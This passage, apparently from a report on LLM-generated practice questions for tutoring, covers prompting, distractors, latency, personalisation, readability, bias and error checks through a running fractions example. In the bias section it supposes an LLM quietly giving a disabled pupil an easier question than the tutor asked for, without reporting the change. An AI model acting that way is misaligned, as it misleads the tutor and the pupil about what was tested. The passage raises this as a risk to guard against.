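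Suppose Nadia's textbook contains the sentence "To add fractions with different denominators, first rewrite them with a common denominator." The program might blank out the last word. This would be a poor question, partly because the plural of the answer appears earlier in the sentence. More importantly, Nadia could fill in the blank correctly and still think that 2/3 + 1/4 is 3/7. VitalSource's system does not work well for mathematics or language teaching. The method can test whether a pupil has understood and remembered a text, but it can't produce a new sum.

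An automatic generator can still produce useful distractors. *Developing, Evaluating, and Refining an Automatic Generator* gives an example from a children's passage about the immune system, which ends by explaining how the body can find and kill germs. With "germs" blanked out, the wrong options are "are", "intestines" and "terrorists". "Are" is ungrammatical and "intestines" makes no sense. "Terrorists" makes sense in that sentence but not in the passage, so a child who picks it may have read only the last line.

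The answer key is the missing word, and the facts are as reliable as the book. Van Campenhout and colleagues chose not to have an LLM write these questions partly because the model might introduce factual errors, and there were far too many questions for people to review. An LLM can still help choose the sentences. *Refining Sentence Selection for Automatic Cloze Question Generation with Large Language Models* reports on 1.3 million attempts at such questions by students using 2,500 textbooks. Questions from sentences that an LLM filter would have rejected were over three times as likely to get a thumbs down.

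### Prompting a language model

An LLM needs neither a template nor a source sentence. A busy teacher might type only this:

> Write a multiple-choice question about adding fractions, with a cycling theme.

Suppose the model returns this question:

> Nadia cycles 2/3 of a trail in the morning and 1/4 of it in the afternoon. What fraction of the trail is left? (a) 1/12 (b) 1/2 (c) 5 (d) 9/10

The marked answer, 1/12, is correct, and the question reads well. But it requires both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer from Nadia won't show which skill she lacks. She can easily rule out 5, and none of the wrong options matches what she would get by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, or by finding 11/12 and forgetting to subtract.

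With an LLM, everything can vary, including the wording, the numbers, the subject and the type of task. Anything can therefore go wrong, and checking one question says little about the next. A fuller prompt reduces the risk. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriMath*, describe a system for Vietnamese school mathematics that specifies the format, the learning outcome, the level, the kind of response and the place in the curriculum. For Nadia, a full specification could look like this:

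- **Skill.** When the pupil has to add two fractions with different denominators, she rewrites both with a common denominator, adds the numerators and keeps the denominator. The question must not need any other operation.
- **Material.** Use the method and vocabulary of the attached textbook page, but do not copy its questions.
- **Format.** Write a short story about a bicycle ride that calls for 2/3 + 1/4, then ask for the total and give four options.
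- **Solution.** Write out every step first, then copy the answer key from the last line.
- **Distractors.** Work out the answer a pupil would reach by (1) adding the tops and the bottoms, (2) changing both denominators to 12 but leaving the numerators alone, and (3) converting both fractions correctly but then adding the denominators.
- **Help.** Write two hints that do not reveal the answer, and one line of feedback for each distractor.

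### What each part of the specification does

The skill has two parts, a condition and a response. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this scheme at Campus AI, a company whose app writes exercises from students' own documents. The condition is the cue for using the knowledge, and the response is what the student then does or recalls. In one of the paper's medical examples, the condition is a U wave on a heart trace and the response is recalling its cause. A question asking Nadia how much of the trail is left would not fit the response, because it also needs subtraction. LearnLab's *Knowledge component*, a reference page for researchers, explains that a student can have a skill without being able to put it into words, so Nadia's response should be something she does. LLMs can also write these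 skill descriptions, but people need to check them. Four college instructors found 12% of 361 descriptions from Campus AI unclear.

Supplying course material usually involves retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In *CODE-GEN*, Duan, Nwanganga and Wang (2026) built such a system for programming courses. Instructors upload learning objectives, sample questions and code. The program splits these into chunks, keeping each objective with its examples, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks for a question on a topic, the program finds the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the request and adds them to the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues instead retrieve old exam questions of the same format and level, to show the model how much reasoning to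 require.

Experts reviewed 288 of the programming questions, and in 98.6% of cases they confirmed an automatic checker's verdict that the question matched its learning objective. Duan and colleagues did not test a version without retrieval, so it is unclear how much the course material contributed to this result. Retrieval also does not guarantee accuracy. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that retrieval controls what evidence the model receives, but the model can still misinterpret a passage it cites correctly.

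A question's format affects how likely its answer key is to be right. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, generated tens of thousands of questions for American English lessons and scored them with an LLM judge. With about a dozen rules in the prompt, at least 98% of the multiple-choice questions from each of two leading models passed. Fill-in-the-blank questions needed about 42 rules, and pass rates across five models still ranged from 82.8% to 96.7%. Three other LLM judges often disagreed about individual questions, but they also scored multiple choice higher overall.

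In Chen and colleagues' view, blanks are harder than multiple-choice questions because the model has to list every word that a pupil could correctly write, rather than making up all the options itself. Rules against listing too many words made it leave out good ones, and rules against leaving out good words made it list too many. Fractions are easier, because a program can work out that 22/24 equals 11/12 without a list. The specification should also name the type of task, such as calculating a total or finding someone else's mistake, or the model may keep producing the same type.

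The solution comes before the key because an LLM writes its text in order, and each part influences what follows. A model that starts with a wrong key may write a solution to justify it. But putting the solution first doesn't always help. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model worked correctly through most of a calculus problem and then gave the answer as 0.5, when its own working led to 4 or −4. For arithmetic, it is safer to give the model a calculator, as Duan and colleagues did. The program can then copy the key from the calculator's result.

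### Distractors that reveal an error

*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) tested a very simple prompt that gives the question and the correct answer and asks for a certain number of "good distractors". Different LLMs produced distractors that resembled one another but were mostly unlike those written by people. This difference does not make the LLMs' distractors worse, but other studies suggest that LLMs only partly capture how pupils go wrong. In 2024, *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* found that LLMs' distractors were mathematically valid but did not fully reflect pupils' common errors. More recently, *FoundationalASSIST* found that LLMs had some success at predicting the most popular wrong option but were much worse at recognising the one that pupils rarely choose. Such a model may write distractors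 that hardly anyone picks. Distractors were also the weakest part of Duan and colleagues' questions. Experts confirmed the checker's approval of them in 79.9% of cases, compared with 86.1% to 98.6% for the other ratings.

The usual remedy is to begin with the misconception. Chen and colleagues have the model list three or four before it drafts anything, and then justify each distractor by completing a sentence that starts "a student who chose X probably thinks". *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) describes a method that generates the misconception, the faulty reasoning and the wrong answer together, and requires them to be consistent. Nadia's specification names the errors itself, so the model only has to follow each one through. The result could be this:

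> Nadia cycles 2/3 of a mile to school and then 1/4 of a mile to a friend's house. How far does she cycle altogether?

| Option | What the pupil probably did | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 11/12 | Correct: 8/12 + 3/12 | "Yes. You counted both distances in twelfths." |
| 3/7 | Added the tops and the bottoms | "3/7 is less than 2/3. Can the whole ride be shorter than its first part?" |
| 3/12 | Changed both denominators to 12 but kept the numerators 2 and 1 | "How many twelfths make 2/3?" |
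| 11/24 | Converted correctly, then added the denominators | "You have 8 twelfths and 3 more twelfths. What size are the pieces now?" |

This is far better than the first attempt, but all three distractors are smaller than 2/3. A pupil who realises that the total must be larger can therefore choose 11/12 without finding a common denominator. One solution is to remove the options and have Nadia type her answer. The tutor can still compare it with the list of expected errors and show the same feedback if she types 3/7.

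The best place to find misconceptions is pupils' own work. A tutor with many users can count how often they give each wrong answer, and it can look at one pupil's record. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (2025) proposes distractors that reflect an individual's misconceptions, much as Tom's tutor offered him 5/16 because he had twice added the denominators.

Hints are harder to write in advance, because pupils get stuck at different points. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) explains that a hint in Cognitive Tutors always suggests a next step that fits the student's approach to the problem. A program that receives only the final answer can't do this, so its hints have to follow one standard method. Nadia's first hint might be "Are thirds and quarters the same size?" and her second might be "What number do both 3 and 4 divide into?"

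### A prepared bank or a question on the spot

The most obvious drawback of writing questions on the spot, instead of taking them from a prepared bank, is that pupils have to wait. Yamauchi, Flanagan and Ogata measured this wait in the summer of 2025 with 120 Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15 (*Time and Trade-offs*). Their system, PRIME, breaks a mathematics problem into steps, asks the pupil which ones they have mastered, and has an LLM write a new question that targets the others. The LLM solves the question before the pupil sees it.

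The wait averaged 57 seconds (22 for the question and 35 for the solution), and the longest was almost five minutes. At the average speed, a pupil who did ten questions would wait nine and a half minutes in total. Yamauchi and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends feedback within about 15 seconds. Experts also tended to give lower validity ratings to questions that took longer to generate, probably because the model had trouble with the harder ones. The model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was already old by late 2026, and a newer one might be faster.

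One of their proposals is to show the question immediately and prepare the solution in the background. This would save more than half the wait, but the pupil might start on a question that turned out to have no solution. Another is to give the pupil a short recall task in the meantime. A tutor could also write the next questions while the pupil is working. If its next choice depends only on whether the current answer is right or wrong, it needs just two questions ready, and it can save the unused one in a question bank.

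More thorough checking takes longer still. Nguyen and colleagues' system, which accepts a question only after it passes three checks in a row, took an average of 136 seconds per question with one small model and 468 seconds with another. With both models, revising and checking accounted for more than three-quarters of the text processed, and the first draft for the rest. Even so, teachers judged only about 56% of the questions they reviewed ready to use. These times hardly matter when a question bank is generated overnight, but they are far too long when a pupil is waiting for the next question.

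An AI tutor that writes questions on the spot can give pupils new questions that suit them, though a bank of prewritten questions can often do the same. If a PRIME problem has five steps, and a pupil has either mastered each one or not, there are 32 possible patterns of mastery. A developer could write several questions for each pattern in advance. But developers can't predict what a student will upload, so an app like Campus AI's has to write its exercises after the upload.

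A personalised question lacks answer data. When hundreds of pupils answer the same question, their answers show how hard it is and whether anyone picks each distractor. Beauchesne and colleagues' records contained 567,000 skills for only 13,000 students, and most of the skills had only one student practising them. An LLM's estimate of difficulty is a poor substitute. Wang, Jiao and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) that all the LLMs they tested struggled to identify hard questions in a reading and writing test, and that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

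Templates avoid much of this problem, because answers to one version provide evidence about the others. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* tried this with the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. Candidates took an experimental test that generated questions from templates as they went. Their scores agreed with their ordinary GRE scores about as closely as scores from two sittings of the GRE agree with each other. This is good evidence for well-designed templates, but there is no such assurance that two questions an LLM writes from scratch are equally hard.

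Several developers have therefore chosen to generate questions ahead of time. *Perspicacious* (Wei, Sutton and Carvalho, 2026) describes a platform for course designers. Its question generator has been built but is not yet part of the live service. For each learning objective, a small LLM writes many questions without regard to quality. The program then discards those that are badly formed, those whose answer key the model gives a probability of 0.9 or less, and those that fit a different objective better. It measures fit by how much the objective raises the probability the model gives the question. The program would remove the weak question about the trail, for example, if an objective on subtracting fractions raised its probability more than one on adding them.

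For EvidenceB's tutor, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues generate hints and feedback in advance as well as exercises, using open-access French textbooks as a reference. Human reviewers estimate whether a flawed exercise would take more or less than a minute to correct, which helps the team decide whether to edit it or generate a new one. The existing algorithm, ZPDES, still chooses each pupil's next exercise by estimating which will bring the most progress. The plan allows an LLM to write for a pupil on the spot only in specific situations, such as when the pupil is still stuck after the prepared hints or has written an open-ended answer.

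An experiment at VitalSource supports some caution about live feedback. In *LLM Feedback Isn't Automatically Better*, Johnson, Dittel and colleagues studied 33,834 cases from April and May 2026 in which a student had filled in a blank incorrectly. They randomly assigned each case either to feedback that an LLM wrote about that mistake or to prepared feedback, typically another sentence from the textbook with the same word missing. The student's next attempt was correct in 16.5% of the LLM cases and 16.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Students in the LLM group were slightly less likely to ask for the answer straight away (61.0% against 64.3%).

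The LLM was GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, and in about 40% of cases the program used prepared feedback instead, mostly because the LLM's version gave away the answer. Recalling a missing word is also different from adding fractions, where explaining the particular mistake may be more useful. But a teacher can write and check that explanation in advance for every error on Nadia's list, and use the LLM only for unexpected answers.

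## Fitting questions to pupils' interests, language and needs

Nadia's question was about a bicycle ride because she had listed cycling as an interest. The tutor could have set the bare sum, 2/3 + 1/4, and tested the same skill. The cycling story may make her keener to answer, but it also gives her more to read, and a carelessly written story can change the mathematics.

### Why a familiar story might help

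One argument for fitting questions to pupils' interests comes from interest theory, as Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*. A task that seems relevant catches a pupil's attention, so she tries harder and uses better strategies, and in time some of her interest may carry over to mathematics. Another argument is that a familiar setting lets pupils use what they already know. Nadia, for example, can reject 3/7 because she knows that a whole ride is longer than its first part.

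Prior knowledge can help only if the story uses numbers the way the pupil does outside school. Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, call this the depth of the personalisation. A problem about how a pupil's Instagram followers change over time has some depth, while one about Instagram's revenue has little. They use "grain size" for how closely the topic matches the individual, so "sport" is coarse and "cycling" is finer. Results for shallow personalisation are mixed. One earlier study they cite found that it raised interest without improving learning, and another found no effect.

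The research as a whole is more encouraging. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) combined results from 34 publications on teaching fitted to learners' interests and found average gains of 0.55 SD in interest, 0.48 SD in remembering the material and 0.36 SD in applying it to something new. The figure for remembering is probably too high, since studies without random assignment found larger effects than true experiments. The figure for applying the material comes from only 375 learners.

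Setting a sum as a story can also make it easier or harder, whatever the story is about. *Pizzas or no pizzas*, a study of 485 pupils in grades 6 to 8, compared fraction problems set as stories with the same problems set as bare sums. It found that stories made it easier to divide fractions and to multiply a fraction by a whole number, but not to add fractions, which is what Nadia is practising.

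### Experiments with stories written by LLMs

The most favourable result for a tutor that writes questions on the spot comes from Taşdelen and Bodemer's (2025) experiment with elementary pupils. Their system wrote word problems personalised to each child, and no teacher checked them first. According to Walkington and colleagues, the problems improved the pupils' motivation, interest and performance.

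Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025), in *EDUMATH*, compared LLM-written problems with human-written ones in grades 3 to 5. Pupils solved one of each on every worksheet and said which they liked better. At one school, 82 fourth-graders did a worksheet a week for four weeks, each with an LLM problem on a topic their teachers thought the class would enjoy. One week, the LLM problem was about Superman collecting bones for his dog, and the human-written problem was about milk bottles for a recycling project. At another school, 12 pupils getting extra help with mathematics received LLM problems based on their own answers to a survey.

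| How the topic was chosen | Solved human-written problem | Solved LLM-written problem | Preferred LLM-written problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the class (82 pupils) | 68.2% | 70.6% | 64.0% |
| For each pupil (12 pupils) | 73.7% | 68.4% | 94.7% |

The second row is based on only 19 worksheets, so the gap between 73.7% and 68.4% is a difference of one worksheet. Preferences were much stronger where each pupil had a personal topic, which fits the idea that finer-grained personalisation works better, though the schools and pupils also differed.

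Only the LLM's problems were personalised, so the pupils may have preferred a story about Superman to one about milk bottles regardless of who wrote it. Their most common reason for preferring the LLM's problem was its topic, and a teacher with enough time could have written the same story. Teachers also screened every worksheet beforehand. The study measured whether pupils could solve the problems and which they liked, but not whether they learned more from them.

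The evidence is thinner for older students. In *Unlimited Practice Opportunities* (2025), 26 computer science students tried programming tasks that an LLM had personalised for them. They were very satisfied with the personalisation and thought it helped them learn, but that benefit is only self-reported. *Learning in Context* (Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2025) found better learning outcomes in a study of 40 university students. However, the system it tested personalised lecture text, for example by explaining neural networks to a pianist through piano practice, so the result may not apply to practice questions.

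Some critics think this personalises the wrong thing. In *Generative AI is Best at Something Teachers Need Least*, Meyer shows two worksheets on ratios, one general and one about baseball, and points out that success on both means getting the same answer as everyone else. Meyer would rather set everyone the same question and let pupils give answers that reflect something about themselves. A tutor can do a little of this even with fractions, for example by asking Nadia to invent a two-part ride totalling 11/12 of a mile and then checking that her numbers add up.

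### Seven teachers and ChatGPT

In the study by Walkington, Feng and colleagues, seven American teachers used ChatGPT to rewrite problems from their mathematics curriculum for seventh-grade pupils, who are about 12 or 13 years old. After two hours of training, each teacher chose up to eight problems from a unit on proportion and percentages. They usually wrote two versions of each problem on different topics, such as sport and food, so that pupils could pick one. They then reviewed the pupils' comments with the researchers and did the same for a unit on equations. Together they taught 521 pupils and wrote 143 problems.

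Teachers usually revised ChatGPT's first draft, sending 415 follow-up prompts, almost three per problem. In 105 of these they named a particular brand, game or celebrity to put in the story. In others they let ChatGPT choose, or asked it what teenagers like. Many prompts addressed unrealistic details. One teacher asked for a driver to obey the speed limit, in a story that had originally been about a plane. Another pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. A third asked for something that seventh-graders would buy, and ChatGPT replaced the story's curtain rods with posters. Each problem took about four minutes, and according to EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom*, Walkington has not seen this effort decrease in three years.

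The pupils were not very impressed, giving the problems an average of 2.46 for being interesting and 2.53 for matching their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. In their written comments, 163 responses implied that the problem was interesting and 243 that it was not. Pupils often asked for a specific game, shop or singer in place of the one they had been given. But a specific reference can put off pupils who don't share the interest, and one pupil was bored "because I don't play Roblox".

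The study had no control group, so it is unclear whether an average rating of 2.46 is an improvement on ordinary textbook problems. Problems that took three to five prompts had slightly higher ratings than the rest. Walkington and colleagues suggest that a few revisions remove the worst faults, but also note that problems needing many prompts may have been harder to begin with, and pupils may like hard problems less.

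### The Persona Problem Builder

The Persona Problem Builder automates much of this revision. A teacher enters a problem from ASSISTments, names a topic, and chooses whether to keep the original numbers. An LLM, GPT-4o in this study, rewrites the problem. Four agents then check it, each with its own instructions:

- The authenticity agent checks whether the story suits the pupils' age and is something they could relate to.
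- The realism agent checks whether the quantities, units and details are plausible for the topic.
- The reading-level agent checks the vocabulary and the complexity of the sentences.
- The hallucination agent checks whether the mathematics is consistent with the original, for instance whether a multiple-choice problem still includes the right answer.

Each agent passes or fails the problem. If any fails it, a fifth agent rewrites it to fix the listed faults, and the checks begin again, for up to five rounds. The teacher can then ask for further changes before sending the problem to pupils.

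Eight seventh-grade teachers, who had already surveyed their pupils' interests, used the program to write 212 problems. They accepted 166 (78%) without changes and made 179 edits to the other 46. The teachers using ChatGPT edited far more, but they were different teachers working on different problems. Accepting a problem also does not prove that it was good, since a busy teacher may accept one that is merely adequate. The table lists the main kinds of edit alongside the complaints in 422 sets of pupil responses.

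| What the agent checks | Teachers' edits | Pupils' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 48 to the topic, 17 to names, 16 to fit the local area | 160 said the topic did not suit them |
| Realism | 20 to a quantity or unit, 10 because something was unrealistic | 6 found something unrealistic |
| Reading level | 7 | 8 found the wording hard, 10 wanted a longer or more detailed story |
| Mathematics | 25 to the explanation or vocabulary, 16 to the numbers | 18 found the mathematics unclear |

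The realism check seems to have been useful. The agents caught many unrealistic details during drafting, and teachers and pupils found few afterwards, though one pupil objected that making eight sushi rolls a minute was "kinda absurd".

Choosing the right topic was much harder. Pupils said they liked the topic in only 83 responses, and said the opposite in about twice as many. One pupil was listening to Taylor Swift when a problem about her came up and thought it was perfect, but another hated her music. No agent can fix this by checking the text, because the same problem suits one pupil and not another. A teacher who writes three or four versions for a whole class will always miss some interests, so Walkington and colleagues see a conflict between matching problems closely to pupils' interests and keeping teachers in control. One pupil objected to the whole idea ("I don't want to like math,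 this feels awful"), while another suggested letting pupils enter their own interests.

The program also made the text harder to read. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which expresses reading difficulty as an American school grade, the average rose from 4.4 for the original problems to 6.6 for the new ones. The formula is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The average problem grew only from 48 to 50 words, so the rise must come from longer sentences, longer words or both. Adding five words to the average sentence, for example, raises the grade by about two. The team suspects that the LLM adjusted the text towards grade 7 because it had information that the pupils were seventh-graders. That level may suit an average reader, but it is harder for a pupil who reads two years below grade level. The formula is also crude, since it rates "basketball" as a harder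 word than "torque". Other measures in the study, such as how concrete the words were, barely changed.

### How an attractive story goes wrong

An LLM can choose a topic that interests a pupil but doesn't suit the mathematics. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna reports an example from the research with the seven teachers, in which the chatbot suggested Minecraft, a very popular game, for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. Almost everything in Minecraft consists of square-sided blocks. Players can build towers that look round from a distance, but the edges run along the sides of the blocks in little steps. A pupil who counts the block sides around a round tower 20 blocks wide will get 80, but the circumference of a real circle of that width is about 63. The game would have been a good choice for area or fractions.

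Ikram, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with four similar checks. They personalised 600 ASSISTments problems using 20 topics that interest students, and compared three ways of turning the checkers' complaints into revisions. One of the problems was simply (−7) × (−1.1), and the topic was the rock band Led Zeppelin. Each method produced a different kind of failure:

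- In one version, a fan writes down −7 and −1.1 and multiplies them. The mathematics is intact, but the band has nothing to do with it.
- In another, a fan buys seven stickers at $1.10 each. This is a sensible story, but the negative numbers have gone, and with them the skill.
- In the third, (−7) × (−1.1) is the change in a player's score in a trivia game. Losing 1.1 points in each of seven rounds would really be 7 × (−1.1), which has a different answer.

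The sticker problem is the most dangerous of these for a tutor. Its answer is $7.70 and the original's is 7.7, so a program that compared only the answers would accept it. The tutor would then credit the pupil with multiplying negative numbers when they had not done so.

A story can also keep the mathematics but get the hobby wrong. A problem about a pizza slice 7 inches long became one about the centre circle of a basketball court, with a radius of 7 inches. The realism check caught this, and the program changed the radius to 7 feet. That version passed, although the radius on a real court is 6 feet, as a keen player might know. In another problem, a pitcher threw 7.1 innings in one game and 3.4 in another, but an inning has three outs, so parts of innings are counted in thirds. The LLM rejected this problem, but the human reviewers, who probably knew little about baseball, accepted it.

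The check for authenticity was the least reliable. On a sample of 45 problems, the LLM agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 51% of the time on authenticity, which is close to chance, and 67% of the time on realism. But the reviewers hardly agreed with one another about authenticity either, so better instructions for the LLM might not help much. Whether a problem about TikTok feels genuine depends on the reader, and none of the reviewers was a middle-school pupil.

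Some failures were predictable. Questions about sports and games tended to have implausible numbers, especially in units on measurement and proportion. Some stories about social media seemed unsuitable or hard to relate to. Adding a story to a bare calculation made it harder to read, because the original had hardly any words. One round of revision removed most of the faults the checkers had found.

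It would be safer to start from the skill and look for an interest that fits it. Cycling suits fractions of a mile, and a video game in which players lose points suits negative numbers. If none of a pupil's interests fits, the tutor can set a plain question. Starting from the skill matters more when a question has to meet several requirements. In *Unlimited Practice Opportunities*, 94% of the personalised programming tasks included the requested concept when there was only one, but only 40% included all the requested concepts when there were three. The comparison varied the number of concepts and not the personalisation, so it shows only that an LLM is more likely to miss a requirement when it is given more of them.

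### Simpler language and different formats

Pupils who are learning in a second language, or who have a disability, may know how to add fractions and still get Nadia's question wrong. To solve a word problem, pupils have to picture the situation, and difficult wording uses up the working memory they need to do so. A tutor can remove such obstacles as long as the question still tests the same skill. Nadia's specification defined the skill as rewriting two fractions with a common denominator and adding them, so each change can be judged against that definition.

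| Change to Nadia's question | Does it still test the skill? |
|---|---|
| Use shorter sentences and commoner words | Yes |
| Translate the story, or explain "altogether" | Yes |
| Read the question aloud | Yes, though it would not if the skill were reading |
| Set 2/3 + 1/4 without a story | Yes, unless she also has to work out that she should add |
| Show one bar divided into thirds and another into quarters | Yes |
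| Show both bars already divided into twelfths | No, because this gives her the common denominator |
| Let her choose an answer instead of typing it | Mostly, but the tutor must allow for guessing |
| Change the sum to 2/4 + 1/4 | No, because the denominators are now the same |

For a pupil who is new to English, the tutor might write: "Nadia rides 2/3 mile to school. Then she rides 1/4 mile to a friend's house. How many miles does she ride in total?" The sum, answer key and likely mistakes stay the same. A blind pupil needs the fractions formatted so that a screen reader reads 2/3 as "two thirds" and not "two slash three". A program can make formatting changes like this without using an LLM to rewrite the question.

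Wording probably matters. Christ and colleagues cite research in which harder text lowered pupils' scores on word problems, particularly among those struggling with mathematics. According to the ChatGPT study, LLMs often make tasks less readable when they rewrite them, which could put pupils learning English at a disadvantage. Teachers in the study sent 27 prompts about readability, such as "Make this less wordy."

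There is much less evidence that LLM-written adaptations help these pupils. At the larger school in the *EDUMATH* study, about 18% of pupils were learning English, but Christ and colleagues collected this information only for the school as a whole, so those pupils' results cannot be separated from the rest. The 12 pupils at the other school, who were getting extra help with mathematics, solved the two kinds of problem about equally well, but the two kinds differed in topic, and neither was deliberately made simpler. The Persona Problem Builder study does not report separate results for pupils with disabilities or those learning English.

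A school could test this itself by randomly giving each pupil in a mixed group either the original or the plain version of a question. If the plain version helps pupils who are learning English much more than it helps fluent readers, the original wording was probably getting in the way. If it helps everybody equally, it may have made the mathematics easier. Simplifying questions for everyone would not suit all pupils, since ten of the comments on the Persona Problem Builder asked for longer or more detailed stories.

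### What happens when the model knows who the pupil is

To adapt a question, a developer might tell the LLM that a pupil is dyslexic, comes from a poor family or is a girl. The risk is that the model will change more than the wording. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) describes an experiment in which nine LLMs acted as teachers and matched explanations to different students. The experiment used more than 17,000 explanations at several levels of difficulty, covering over 4,000 subjects and 27 attributes such as race, sex, income and disability. All the leading models had similar biases, which were largest for income and disability, and smallest for sex or gender and for race or ethnicity.

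This experiment tested explanations, not practice questions, and the models are now old. It is evidence of a risk in generated questions but doesn't measure its size. But the consequences could be worse for questions, because the tutor uses the answers to decide what comes next. Suppose an LLM is told that Tom has a disability and, without reporting the change, gives him 1/4 + 1/4 instead of 3/8 + 2/8. He gets it right, the learner model raises its estimate of his ability, and he moves on without having shown that he can work at the intended level. If the LLM gives him a harder question than the tutor asked for, the estimate may wrongly fall.

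The simplest precaution is to tell the LLM what to change without saying why. An instruction such as "use sentences of no more than 12 words and keep the numbers the same" is enough to adapt the wording without revealing that the pupil is dyslexic, and it sends less personal data to the supplier. The tutor, not the LLM, should keep choosing the skill and the difficulty.

Even if a request leaves out a pupil's sex and background, the pupil's name and interests can suggest them. Teachers using the Persona Problem Builder often asked for their own pupils' names in the stories. Bias can also appear in the story itself. In the ChatGPT study, the model turned a problem about a boy and a girl into one about two boys. A developer can look for such patterns by sending the same request many times, changing only the name or the stated sex or background, and comparing the results. The stories may differ,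 but the operation, the size of the numbers and the reading level should stay the same on average.

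## Catching wrong, ambiguous and unsolvable questions

A question can fit a pupil's skill, interests and reading level and still be faulty. A person can check Nadia's question about the ride to school by adding 2/3 and 1/4 and comparing the total with the answer key. But this finds only one kind of fault, a wrong answer in the key, and a tutor that writes thousands of questions a day needs programs to do most of the checking.

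### What can be wrong with a question

*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) lists twelve kinds of fault in multiple-choice questions that LLMs wrote for data science courses. The team typically had to generate at least 15 questions to get five good ones. The six faults below matter most in a tutor that marks answers automatically.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the pupil |
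|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 3/8 + 2/8, with 5/16 as the key | The tutor marks 5/8 wrong |
| Two defensible answers | "Which number is a common denominator for 2/3 and 1/4?", with 12 as the key and 24 as a distractor | The tutor marks 24 wrong |
| Missing information | "Nadia cycles 2/3 of a mile to school and then on to a friend's house. How far does she cycle altogether?" | She has to guess the second distance |
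| Impossible quantities | "Nadia cycles 2/3 of a trail before lunch and another 1/2 of it after lunch. How much is left?" | A careful pupil gets −1/6 and thinks she has made a mistake |
| Off-syllabus content | 3/8 + 2/8 as a percentage, before the class has studied percentages | A wrong answer lowers the estimate for the wrong skill |
| Hint that contradicts the key | The key is 11/12, but the hint tells Nadia to include the ride home | A pupil who asks for help does worse than one who does not |

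Some of these faults are easier to spot than others. The question about common denominators reads well, so its ambiguity is easy to miss, though adding the word "lowest" would fix it. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) notes that a distractor may be ungrammatical, implausible or defensible as a second answer, and that these problems need different forms of review. A simple program can find two identical options, but a person or a more capable program has to work through the question to find out whether 24 is a defensible answer.

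Hints and feedback can be wrong even when the answer key is right. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines 2,389 pieces of LLM feedback on answers to statistics exams. About 7% contained an error, although the LLM had been given the correct answers. In one case, the LLM rejected a student's answer of 0.30 euros because the correct answer was given as 30 cents. Feedback was faulty for 2.6% of correct answers and 11% of incorrect ones, so the students who most needed an explanation were the most likely to get a bad one. *WIP* (2025), a paper on a tutor for circuit analysis, reports a student's complaint that the tutor marked an answer wrong although it matched the one displayed as correct. These two marking errors are a good reason to have an ordinary program compare the answer with the key and to use the LLM only to explain the result.

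### How common the faults are

The most useful figures come from Beauchesne and colleagues, who all work at the company Campus AI. They report that a panel of LLM judges rejects about 36% of generated exercises before any student sees them. Eight experienced teachers of Advanced Placement courses (university-level courses in American high schools) then rated 446 exercises that had passed. The teachers rated 86.5% good, 5.6% confusing, 3.6% as having several valid answers, 2.2% factually incorrect and 2.0% irrelevant.

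The 36% shows how strict the panel is, not how many drafts were bad, because the teachers rated only the drafts that passed. The 2.2% is a better guide to what students see, but it represents only ten exercises, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.2% to 4.1%. Most exercises also had only one rater, and teachers often disagree about such labels.

Exercises with several valid answers belong in the count too, because a student who gives one of them will lose the mark if the tutor accepts only another. These exercises and the incorrect ones together make up 5.8% of the sample.

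*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,477 mathematics problems from a published curriculum with problems that six LLMs wrote for units from grade 6 to high-school algebra. It found that 99.9% of the problems from GPT-5.2 and 100.0% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash were solvable, compared with 98.3% of the human-written problems and 92.6% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the team trained Llama further to prefer human-written problems to machine-written ones, its share of solvable problems fell to 76.1%. A supplier that adapts a small model to sound more like a teacher should therefore check again that its problems can be solved.

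A solvable problem may still have the wrong answer key. For example, 3/8 + 2/8 is solvable even if the key gives 5/16 instead of 5/8. The models in this study wrote problems without answers, so there were no keys to check. The study also counted a problem as solvable if it had at least one valid answer, so the question with both 12 and 24 among its options would pass.

Three LLM judges rated each problem, and people settled the 1,616 cases in which the judges disagreed, overturning the majority 26% of the time. A faulty problem could still have been counted as solvable if all three judges missed the fault. The small lead over the human-written problems also doesn't prove that LLMs write better ones, because the models mostly set routine calculations, which are easier to get right.

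The same judges checked whether each problem suited its unit. Only 85.4% of the human-written problems passed, a much lower share than for problems from the leading models. Tan and colleagues looked at 79 of the human-written problems that had failed and found that they were review problems, which the curriculum had included on purpose. A check for off-syllabus content needs to account for the earlier topics a pupil is supposed to revisit, or it will reject useful practice.

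### What one bad question does

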